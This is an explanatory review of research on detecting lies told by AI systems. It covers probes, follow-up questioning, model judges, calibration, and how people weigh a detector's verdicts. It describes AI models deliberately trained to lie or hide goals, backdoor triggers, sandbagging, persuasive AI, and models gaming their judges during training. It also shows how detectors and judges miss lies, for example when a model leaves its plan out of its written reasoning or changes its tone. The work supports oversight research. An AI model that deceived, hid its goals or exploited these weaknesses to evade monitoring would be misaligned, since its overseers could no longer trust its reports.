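### Knowing which statements are lies

All these calculations require known answers. People can often find the answers to questions about software or COVID-19, but Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples they need for questions about deception.

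One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and only this counts as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice probably resembles the dog. This matters for testing because strategic deception and learned responses may have little in common inside the model, so a detector could recognise one and miss the other.

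Role-play also makes it hard to label a model's statements as deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of AI honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, which MASK would label dishonest. But it wrote the reply as fiction, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made about prompts from real users. They admit that asking whether a scenario is realistic may itself make a model suspicious. Nobody knows whether the model was deceiving anyone or only playing a part, like an actor who says false things on stage.

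A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. It then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. But when the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", it stopped claiming to be Qwen as soon as the user told it to stop role-playing. This suggests that the plain instruction had changed the model's belief about itself and that it was not merely obeying. If so, its answer was sincere, though a tester might mislabel it a lie because the same model calls itself Gemini elsewhere.

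Labels can also be wrong for simpler reasons. MASK checks each reply against a single fact. In one scenario, it labelled a model honest for admitting that church staff knew about rodents in the building, even though the model invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and who was dealing with them. Another data set pairs dangerous biology questions with a warning that a correct answer will help someone build a weapon. It counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model can otherwise answer the question correctly. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check the answer key for these cases, and it disagreed with the key in 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

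Such errors can ruin a calibration test. If all those disagreements were labelling errors and the test had equal numbers of each label, an overseer who was always right and always certain would appear wrong in nearly a quarter of cases.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find each useful but insufficient. Testers could look for statements the model believes to be false, without asking whether it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but testers still have to know what the model believes, and role-play and trained reflexes remain a problem.

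Testers could also rely on a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such a plan as sound evidence of deception in current models. The absence of a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model can deceive without recording its plan. Testers can therefore use written reasoning to identify lies reliably, but not to confirm the honest statements that a calibration test also needs. More capable models may also learn to plan a deception without writing it down.

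A third approach is to build model organisms, AI models that researchers deliberately train to lie. Ordinary training changes what a model does but may not change what it believes. Researchers can try to implant a belief by training the model on invented documents, but this sometimes fails, especially for implausible beliefs. They can also train the model to hide its belief more thoroughly, which makes it harder to check whether the model holds that belief.

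Instead of building AI systems that lie, researchers could study deception that arises on its own, particularly in AI agents whose actions may contradict their words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this work, but real cases have even more possible explanations than constructed ones. Finally, researchers could train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also recognises strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object only that nobody can check whether this has worked without confirmed examples of strategic deception.

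### What planted lies can establish

A test on planted lies can still be useful. If the labels are right, it shows how well calibrated an overseer's probabilities are for lies of that kind at that base rate. It can also reveal faults that are likely to matter elsewhere, since we have no reason to trust an overseer's confidence about subtle lies if she is overconfident about clumsy ones.

An overseer who is well calibrated on planted lies may be less so on lies that nobody planted. Suppose she marks 80 of 100 planted lies and 20 of 100 honest statements "80% likely" to be lies, and the rest "20% likely". If half of all statements are lies, both marks are accurate. Now suppose she marks only 40 of 100 unplanted lies "80% likely" and treats honest statements as before. Of the statements she marks "80% likely", 67% are then lies, which is a tolerable error. But she marks 60 lies and 80 honest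 statements "20% likely", so 43% of those are lies. Her "20% likely" mark is off by 23 percentage points, compared with 13 for her "80% likely" mark.

The way researchers plant a lie can affect how easy it is to detect. Cooney and colleagues found that one detector had a balanced accuracy of 85% on a model instructed to conceal what it knew about the user's gender, but did worse on models trained to conceal the same thing. Lies that emerge from some other part of a model's training could be easier or harder to detect than either of these.

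Cooney and colleagues also point out that such tests are circular. To prove that a planted statement is a lie, the tester must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. So a test can include only lies that some method can already expose. The model may also recognise the test and lie less skilfully than it would in real use. The researchers who build the test usually have far less computing power than the developers of the most advanced models, so their planted lies may be easier to catch.

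Smith and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require anyone to label individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which it sometimes pays to lie, and only one of them can consult a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is giving it useful information. The designers would have to make sure that the detector wasn't merely recognising features of the game, such as which player has the villain's role. A higher win rate would show that the detector can help distinguish lies from honest statements, but not whether it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

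## An AI's stated confidence and lie-detector scores as evidence

An overseer can also ask an AI system how sure it is. The answer could mean how likely the system thinks its claim is to be true, or how firmly it would defend the claim if challenged. *Confidently Deceptive* calls the first belief and the second commitment. The two usually match in an honest speaker, but a liar may firmly defend a claim it thinks is false.

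The researchers had three language models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) rate both belief and commitment in ten steps as part of each answer. When instructions told the models to answer falsely, their belief in the resulting deceptive answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their commitment averaged between 0.21 and 0.52. When the instructions also told Qwen to report the highest confidence it could justify, its average commitment on one set of scenarios rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief stayed below 0.08.

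Two other sets of scenarios put the models under pressure without asking for falsehoods. An AI monitor, given the models' reasoning and the correct answers, flagged some responses as deceptive. For Qwen and GLM, average commitment was higher than average belief among the flagged responses and lower among the rest.

Low belief is therefore a possible warning sign. Its AUROC, the probability that a deceptive answer has a lower belief rating than an honest one, reached 0.99 for instructed deception and 0.89 for uninstructed deception. The 0.99 overstates how well belief detects deception because it pools answers given under different instructions, so it partly measures how well belief separates models told to lie from models told to be truthful. Without any instruction to lie, the AUROC on the two sets of scenarios was 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Commitment predicted deception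 less well, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen.

Asking each system how strongly it believes its answer could help the engineer whose two systems disagree about the login page. An honestly mistaken system should report high belief in its wrong answer, whereas a lying one should report low belief if it answers candidly. She could also show the disputed answer to a fresh copy of the model, without the original instructions. When the researchers did this with answers given under neutral instructions, Qwen and GLM reported an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 in the flagged answers and 0.77 to 0.81 in the others.

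A system's stated confidence can expose a lie about the login page only if the system then reports its confidence truthfully. The models in these tests had little reason to hide their doubts, but a system that wanted to mislead the engineer would have strong reason to overstate its confidence too.

The method also failed on some models with a backdoor, a hidden rule learned in training. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly but gave the wrong answer when the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two models with this trigger rated their belief in the false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 on average. For one of them, neither belief nor commitment separated false answers from true ones better than chance. These models may have believed their false answers, in which case they were not lying, but an engineer who relied on their reported belief would still have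 accepted the answers.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Readers can see how an answer sounds but not how strongly the system believes it. In a blind comparison, student volunteers read two deceptive answers to the same prompt and chose the one they would be more likely to follow. They chose the answer with higher reported commitment 78% of the time. The answers may have differed in other ways, so the experiment does not show that commitment itself persuaded the volunteers.

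Training can raise commitment by accident. The researchers trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical option, with no confidence ratings or instructions to deceive. After this training, the share of deceptive answers with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on one of the other sets of scenarios, while average belief barely changed.

Other experiments have measured persuasion directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a policy statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat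 did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI systems also used fewer words of strong conviction than the human persuaders (though also fewer hedges), so an overseer can't protect herself just by discounting a confident tone.

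People could barely tell when a persuader was saying false things. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. These people were discussing policies, and nobody had asked them to look for falsehoods, so this is only indirect evidence about overseers. But it fits psychologists' findings that people are poor at detecting lies. It also suggests limiting how much an AI system may write in its own defence, which is an easy precaution.

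The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but that would not help an overseer who rules on a dispute immediately.

It is now less clear whether training on human approval makes models misleading. Wen and colleagues, whose experiment with long passages opens this report, also ran one with computer programs. They trained a model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Their error rate rose from 31% to 46% after the training.

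In their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. That incentive is still a good reason for caution, but an overseer should put little weight on the numbers from these experiments.

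### How AI lie detectors work

A lie detector for AI systems can use information that a reader of the final answer lacks. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared three broad kinds of detector.

The simplest lie detector is another AI model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro each conversation without the hidden instructions and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how sure it was that the suspect model had lied. They counted ratings of 8 or more as alarms.

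Another kind of lie detector asks follow-up questions, on the theory that a model that has just lied will answer them slightly differently. One detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspect statement. For each question, it records how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no". A classifier trained on known lies then combines the 50 numbers into a score.

An activation probe instead uses the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train one. The researcher tells the model to act as an honest person in one run and as a deceptive person in another, and inserts the same statement as its reply both times. The probe uses only the beginning, such as "The blue whale is the...", so that it can't simply learn to recognize false facts. A logistic regression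 then learns a weight for each internal number. It adds up the weighted numbers and a constant to get a total z, and converts this into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the probability, in data like the training data, that the model had the dishonest instruction, not the probability that system B is lying about the login page.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation in the probes' performance. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe with the standard wording had an AUROC of 0.37, meaning it tended to give honest statements higher lie scores than the lies. A probe whose instructions described lying under pressure reached 0.70 on the same set.

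Across ten sets of deceptive statements, the standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.69, and the best single alternative averaged 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each set afterwards raised the average to 0.80, but that required knowing which statements were deceptive. An overseer who suspects a lie may also not know what kind of lie to expect.

Cooney and colleagues also developed a probe that examines a model's internal activations as it answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied in its last message. The answer may be another lie, but the activations may still differ depending on whether the earlier message was a lie.

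### Turning a score into a probability

An overseer needs to know how often statements with a given score prove to be lies. Logistic recalibration estimates this from cases with known answers. It assumes that each extra point on the score multiplies the odds of a lie by the same amount, which gives a formula with two unknown numbers, a and b:

ln(odds of a lie) = a + b × score

Suppose a detector gives scores from 0 to 10, and a tester collects 100 statements at each of three scores. The middle column shows how many of each 100 are lies when the statements come from models instructed to lie or be honest. The last column shows the results of a second test, on models trained to lie.

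| Score | Lies per 100, models told to lie | Lies per 100, models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 80 | 60 |

In the first test, the odds of a lie are 1 to 4 at a score of 2 and rise to 4 to 1 at a score of 8. The best fit has a = −2.31 and b = 0.46, so each point multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The formula also gives a probability for scores the tester never saw. A score of 7 means a 72% chance of a lie, and a score of 10 means 91%, although the second figure assumes the pattern continues beyond the data.

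Recalibration keeps the statements in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. The value of *a* depends on the share of lies in the test, which is half here, so it needs adjusting where lies are rarer.

The more serious problem is that the formula may not work for another kind of lie. In the second test, a score of 8 justifies only 60% confidence. An overseer who used the formula from the first test would say 80% and could not detect the mistake from the scores alone.

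### Detectors and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues found that real detectors have much the same problem. They first tested four detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, told to lie or be honest about trivia questions. Half of the instructions to lie also told the model to maintain its lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging because overseers will most need to check those models.

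A false statement by a model organism is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of these trained models and found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them.

Asking a model about itself is not always reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many earlier model organisms, wrongly confessed to four hidden behaviours in 18% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

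Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms of their own and checked their beliefs. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, such as knowing that the user is a woman but denying it. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under those instructions and had another AI model tidy them up. They discarded responses whose written reasoning did not clearly show the belief, then trained the model on the rest without the instructions, so that it would show the behaviour unprompted.

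They also looked for signs of the belief in situations unlike the training examples. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery and being pleased with the trip, one model used feminine forms for the speaker. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. On questions like the translation, models trained to believe that the user was a man or a woman acted on that belief 60% of the time when built from one base model and 78% when built from a newer one. A rate of 100% would not be expected, because the models could answer many of these questions properly without using the belief.

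Detectors that did not use the written reasoning did much worse on these models than on the same base models under instructions to lie:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe using "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
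| 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first row suggests that weak discrimination is only part of the problem. If the scores for lies and honest statements follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means that the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 68%. The probe's balanced accuracy was only 52%, so roughly half of its fall from 85% came from a badly placed threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds so that 1% of ordinary responses would trigger an alarm. Setting a better threshold would require examples of lies from models like these, which an overseer is unlikely to have for a new system.

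A threshold error can also make a detector look better than it is, as the coding mistake described in the previous section did.

The detectors failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to conceal what it knew about the user's gender, the first probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so they seem not to work on this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe struggled only with the trained version.

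The AI judge that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers had trained the models only on examples whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge could read the same kind of reasoning. The judge would presumably do worse on a model that left its plans out of its written reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't justify claiming, for example, a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal. They think detectors may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

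### Better probes for hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues later reported much better results on some of the same models. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood that the model should recognize from the conversation itself. In one conversation, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Labeling such conversations requires little guesswork about what the model believes. The most elaborate probe is a small neural network that combines information from several layers of the model and from every word of the last exchange.

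In the main test of hidden goals, two model organisms each deny having a particular goal, but one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, the conversations look alike, so nobody could tell which one is lying by reading them. The 94% detection rate and 3% false-alarm rate used in the earlier calculations come from this test.

Performance varied across the eight model organisms tested, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The earlier study's poor results were therefore partly due to its probes, and lies by trained models can sometimes be detected.

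The new tests favoured the detector in some ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the written reasoning, and honest denials that it did not flag. The 94% and 3% figures also depend on a threshold set with data similar to the test data. An overseer judging a new system would have to set the threshold without such data.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Even a model that is likely to deny its lie may give a higher probability to admitting one than an honest model would. Anyone who can see a model's word probabilities could try this method before building a probe.

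The probes also worked on false statements that researchers hadn't planted. Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On 90 questions about these subjects, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The test left out answers that an AI judge found neither clearly deceptive nor clearly truthful, but an overseer would have to deal with those too.

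One model organism shows how an audit could miss a hidden goal even with a good lie-detection probe. The model's instructions said whether the user was a business customer or a free user. With business customers, it steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. With free users, it behaved normally. The probe flagged nearly all its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. An engineer who questioned it as a free user would get a denial and no alarm from the probe, and might wrongly take the missing alarm as independent confirmation of the denial.

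### How people use a detector's verdict

Even an accurate detector helps only if the overseer gives its verdicts the right weight. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 373 people. Each read ten accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident, half of which contained lies. A slider showed a fictitious AI detector's verdict and its confidence, and participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The detector was right 54% of the time for half the participants and 89% of the time for the others.

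Participants were reluctant to agree that a statement was a lie. When the better detector called a statement a lie, their own ratings were on average 17 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's score on a 100-point scale. With the worse detector, the difference was 22 points. When the detectors called a statement true, participants' ratings differed in the other direction by only 3 and 8 points, respectively.

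Participants also departed further from an accusation the more confident it was. This could be partly arithmetic, since someone who halves every rating will move a strong one further than a weak one. But that would affect "true" verdicts equally, and the size of participants' departures from those did not vary significantly with the detector's confidence. People seem to be especially reluctant to accept a confident accusation.

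The researchers assigned the detector's confidence levels at random, so "very confident" verdicts were right no more often than "indecisive" ones. The experiment therefore can't show that participants were wrong to distrust the detector's confidence. With the better detector, participants should ideally have treated every verdict as about 89% likely to be right, which would have meant strengthening the hesitant accusations and only slightly weakening the most confident ones.

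People's changes to the better detector's judgments reduced accuracy. The detector alone had an AUROC of 0.90, while people using it reached only 0.76. With the worse detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector alone 0.54, a difference that could easily be chance. Loconte and colleagues describe a similar result from 2021, in which a detector was 69% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to chance level after people adjusted or overruled its verdicts.

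People who thought they were better than the detector departed from it more (a correlation of .34). Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people start by presuming honesty and fear the social consequences of a false accusation. Participants earned nothing extra for correct verdicts, so they may not have tried as hard as a professional would. The finding that the effect of confidence depended on the detector's accuracy is fragile, because it disappeared when the researchers added back 120 people they had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks.

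In a 2024 experiment that Loconte and colleagues cite, participants who chose to see an algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than participants who saw it automatically. An engineer who runs a detector because she already suspects an AI system may therefore trust its alarm too much.

It would be safer for an overseer to combine her own judgment with a lie detector's by calculation. Suppose half of all statements are lies and the detector is 89% accurate on both lies and honest statements, so that an alarm means an 89% chance of a lie. The overseer then reads the statement and thinks it is true. People on average accept 53% of lies and 61% of truths, so the odds of a lie should be multiplied by 0.53/0.61, or 0.87. If her errors are independent of the detector's, the probability of a lie falls only from 89% to about 88%. She should depart much further from the detector's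 result only if she has better evidence than her impression of the text, such as server logs that show what the system did.

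## Language models as overseers

The engineer could also have a third AI model judge for her, by giving it both systems' answers about the login page and asking which to believe. Model judges are fast and cheap, and there are three common ways to get a confidence estimate from one.

### Three ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model judge is to prompt the judge to pick an answer and give a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is.

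One can also look at the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. Before it writes "A" or "B", the model computes a raw score for each. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, convert the two scores, a and b, into a probability:

probability of A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, the confidence in A is 88%.

The remaining way to measure the model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count the verdicts. If eight of ten runs pick A, its confidence in A is 80%.

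*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these numbers are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another. Tian and colleagues compared them on 350 difficult pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for four of their 14 judges:

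| Judge | Verdicts right | Stated number | Word probability | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55–56% | 33 | 43 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42–43% | 47 | 54 | 54 |

Most of the judges were badly overconfident whichever way the researchers asked. GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time, so an error of 35 points implies that its ten runs agreed with each other almost every time. When the judges stated a number, only four of the 14 had a better Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. (Llama did worse than guessing, and the weakest judge was right only 20% of the time. Unusable verdicts may have counted as wrong, which would exaggerate the overconfidence of the weakest judges.)

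*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found a similar fault in small models, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. But word probabilities can be uninformative too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search, and every model's average confidence in its yes-or-no verdicts was above 95% for both right and wrong verdicts.

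Repeated runs of a model can agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 runs per question. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its runs agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. Ding suggests that training on human feedback may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The models were answering questions, not judging other systems, but a judge that misreads the login code the same way every time would look as certain as one that reads it correctly.

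Logistic recalibration, described in the previous section, can lower a judge's inflated confidences, but it can't help much if nearly all of them are the same.

### Language models as judges of lies

Researchers have mostly tested model judges on lies told by people. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that early models judged 67% to 99% of statements true, compared with 59% to 64% for people.

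Later models can err in either direction. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends. In one study, the model was strongly biased towards judging statements to be lies. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. It therefore accused 80.5% of the honest speakers, so its "lie" verdict had a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. Although such a judge catches most lies, its accusations should barely change an overseer's confidence.

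Models that reason step by step before answering seem to do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. In the main comparison, reasoning models called 59% of the reviews true, and other models called 71% true. OpenAI's o3 did best, judging 74.5% of reviews correctly when the prompt mentioned that the review might be deceptive. Its "lie" verdicts were right 74% of the time, but that would fall to 24% if only one review in ten were fake.

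The wording of the prompt often changes how readily a model answers "deceptive" without making it more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku called 79.5% of the reviews true with a neutral prompt and 55.5% with one stating that half were deceptive, but its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.5%. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that asking smaller models to reason step by step made them more likely to answer "deceptive", but this effect was largely absent in larger models. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, letting the models look up passages from the main publications on each theory of deception did not improve their accuracy, which stayed at about 55%, close to the human average.

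Programs trained on labelled lies do better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results for 3,653 such programs and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4%. Language models were no better than much simpler methods. Accuracy was about 5 points lower when researchers tested a program on a different data set from the one it was trained on, as is usually the case for an overseer. Only 12% of the reports used fully verifiable statements. Loconte and colleagues think 70% to 75% may be a ceiling for current methods, since techniques that rely on people coding the statements by hand are about as accurate.

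There is less evidence about lies told by AI systems, and the results depend heavily on how the judge's instructions define a lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a judge on the same 200 answers from one model, giving the judge two different prompts. The judge called 57.5% of the answers deceptive with one prompt and 74% with the other. Only the stricter prompt counted the 33 disputed answers as deceptive, and a person who hadn't seen the verdicts labelled 85% of those answers deceptive too. Many of the disputes seem to have concerned lies of omission, which the stricter prompt handled better. An engineer who wants to know whether system B is hiding something about the login page should therefore tell the judge that leaving out an important fact counts as deception.

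### Why seven judges barely beat one

Asking one model the same question seven times is like polling a panel of seven copies, which helps only if the copies make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between the copies' errors, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. On a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of a single Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels of a single MiniMax model.

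Their formula for a panel's accuracy assumes that some questions are easier for the model than others. Each question has its own probability that a copy will answer it correctly, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution with two parameters:

α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of a single judge and ρ is the error correlation. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0, and on nearly every question the copies are either almost always right or almost always wrong.

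Suppose a single judge is right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.95, so s is about 0.053. The probability that all seven copies are right is the product of (α + i)/(s + i) for i from 0 to 6, which is 67.4%. Replacing α with β gives the probability that all seven are wrong, 27.5%. The copies are therefore unanimous 94.9% of the time, and when they are, they are right 71% of the time (67.4/94.9).

| Error correlation | Majority right | Unanimous | Right when unanimous |
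|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 8% | 99.7% |
| 0.68 | 71% | 68% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 95% | 71% |

An overseer who treated the seven copies as independent would take their unanimous verdict as near-proof, but it should raise her confidence by only one point. She would learn more from a split vote. With a correlation of 0.95, the copies disagree about 5% of the time, and when they do, the majority is right only about half the time.

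The formula's predictions for real panels of copies were always within 2 points of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically 8 or 9 points off. For example, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, and panels of three and five copies were right 47.5% and 48.2% of the time.

Different models also share many errors, even when they are of different kinds. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took 84 of the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, and checked the language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive language models repeated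 nearly as many. Language models also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

Suppose the engineer's first judge is 80% likely to be right and a second judge agrees with it. If the second judge repeats 96% of the first one's errors, its agreement raises that probability to just under 81%, even if it always agrees when the first judge is right. If it repeats only half of the errors, the probability rises to 89%.

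The 96% is best read with some caution, because "wrong" here means different from the human raters' verdict. Where several people had rated the texts, most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the language models also repeated errors on cases where the raters all agreed.

### Answer order, tone and other surface features

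Model judges also respond to features unrelated to which answer is right. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts and the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. Irrelevant padding also swayed the judges, though it affected the stronger ones less.

The newest language models are less sensitive to the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models and eight decision models. They subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when they resent the same prompt, which Yang and colleagues did not do. On this measure, swapping the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for the five language models from 2026, compared with 21% and 37% for the two older ones. All eight decision models were biased by order, although the prompt told them to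 ignore it. Five of them also tended to side with an answer that most people supposedly preferred, which none of the 2026 language models did to a comparable degree.

Tone had the largest effect on the decision models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone also swayed the 2026 language models. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so part of the drop could reflect a fair judgment of quality. Even so, a system trying to win a dispute could experiment with tone far more easily than it could change the facts.

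On ordinary user questions, the decision models' calibration errors ranged from 7 to 25 points, and the better-calibrated models were no less prone to these biases. A model's confidence did partly predict whether its verdict would change. In most of the tests, the irrelevant change reversed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and only 3% of those given with more than 90%. But an emotional tone, or an invented citation added to the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts.

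Decision models are still attractive because a typical language model from 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict. An engineer can remove the effect of the order of the answers by asking a decision model twice, with the answers swapped, and averaging the two probabilities, but there is no similarly simple way to remove the effect of tone.

### Training against the judge

Training a model on a model judge's verdicts, like training it on human approval, rewards wrong answers that the judge accepts. If convincing the judge is easier than solving the problem, the model increasingly gives answers whose errors the judge misses.

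In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) observed this in small models trained on school mathematics problems. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and they stayed fixed during training. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model under three judges from the same family. The last column gives the highest possible share of accepted answers that were right, assuming that the judge accepted every right answer.

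| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers accepted | Answers right | Accepted answers right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 49% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 58% → 27% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 70% → 57% |

The strongest judge held up best, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 16% to about 47% during training. In one wrong answer it accepted, a somewhat larger model worked through the problem correctly until the final sum, where it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

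The 0.5-billion-parameter model made no clear progress even when Wang rewarded it for truly correct answers, so the judge did not cause every disappointing result. A model three times as large gained about 5 percentage points with that reward, but showed no clear gain when a judge decided the reward.

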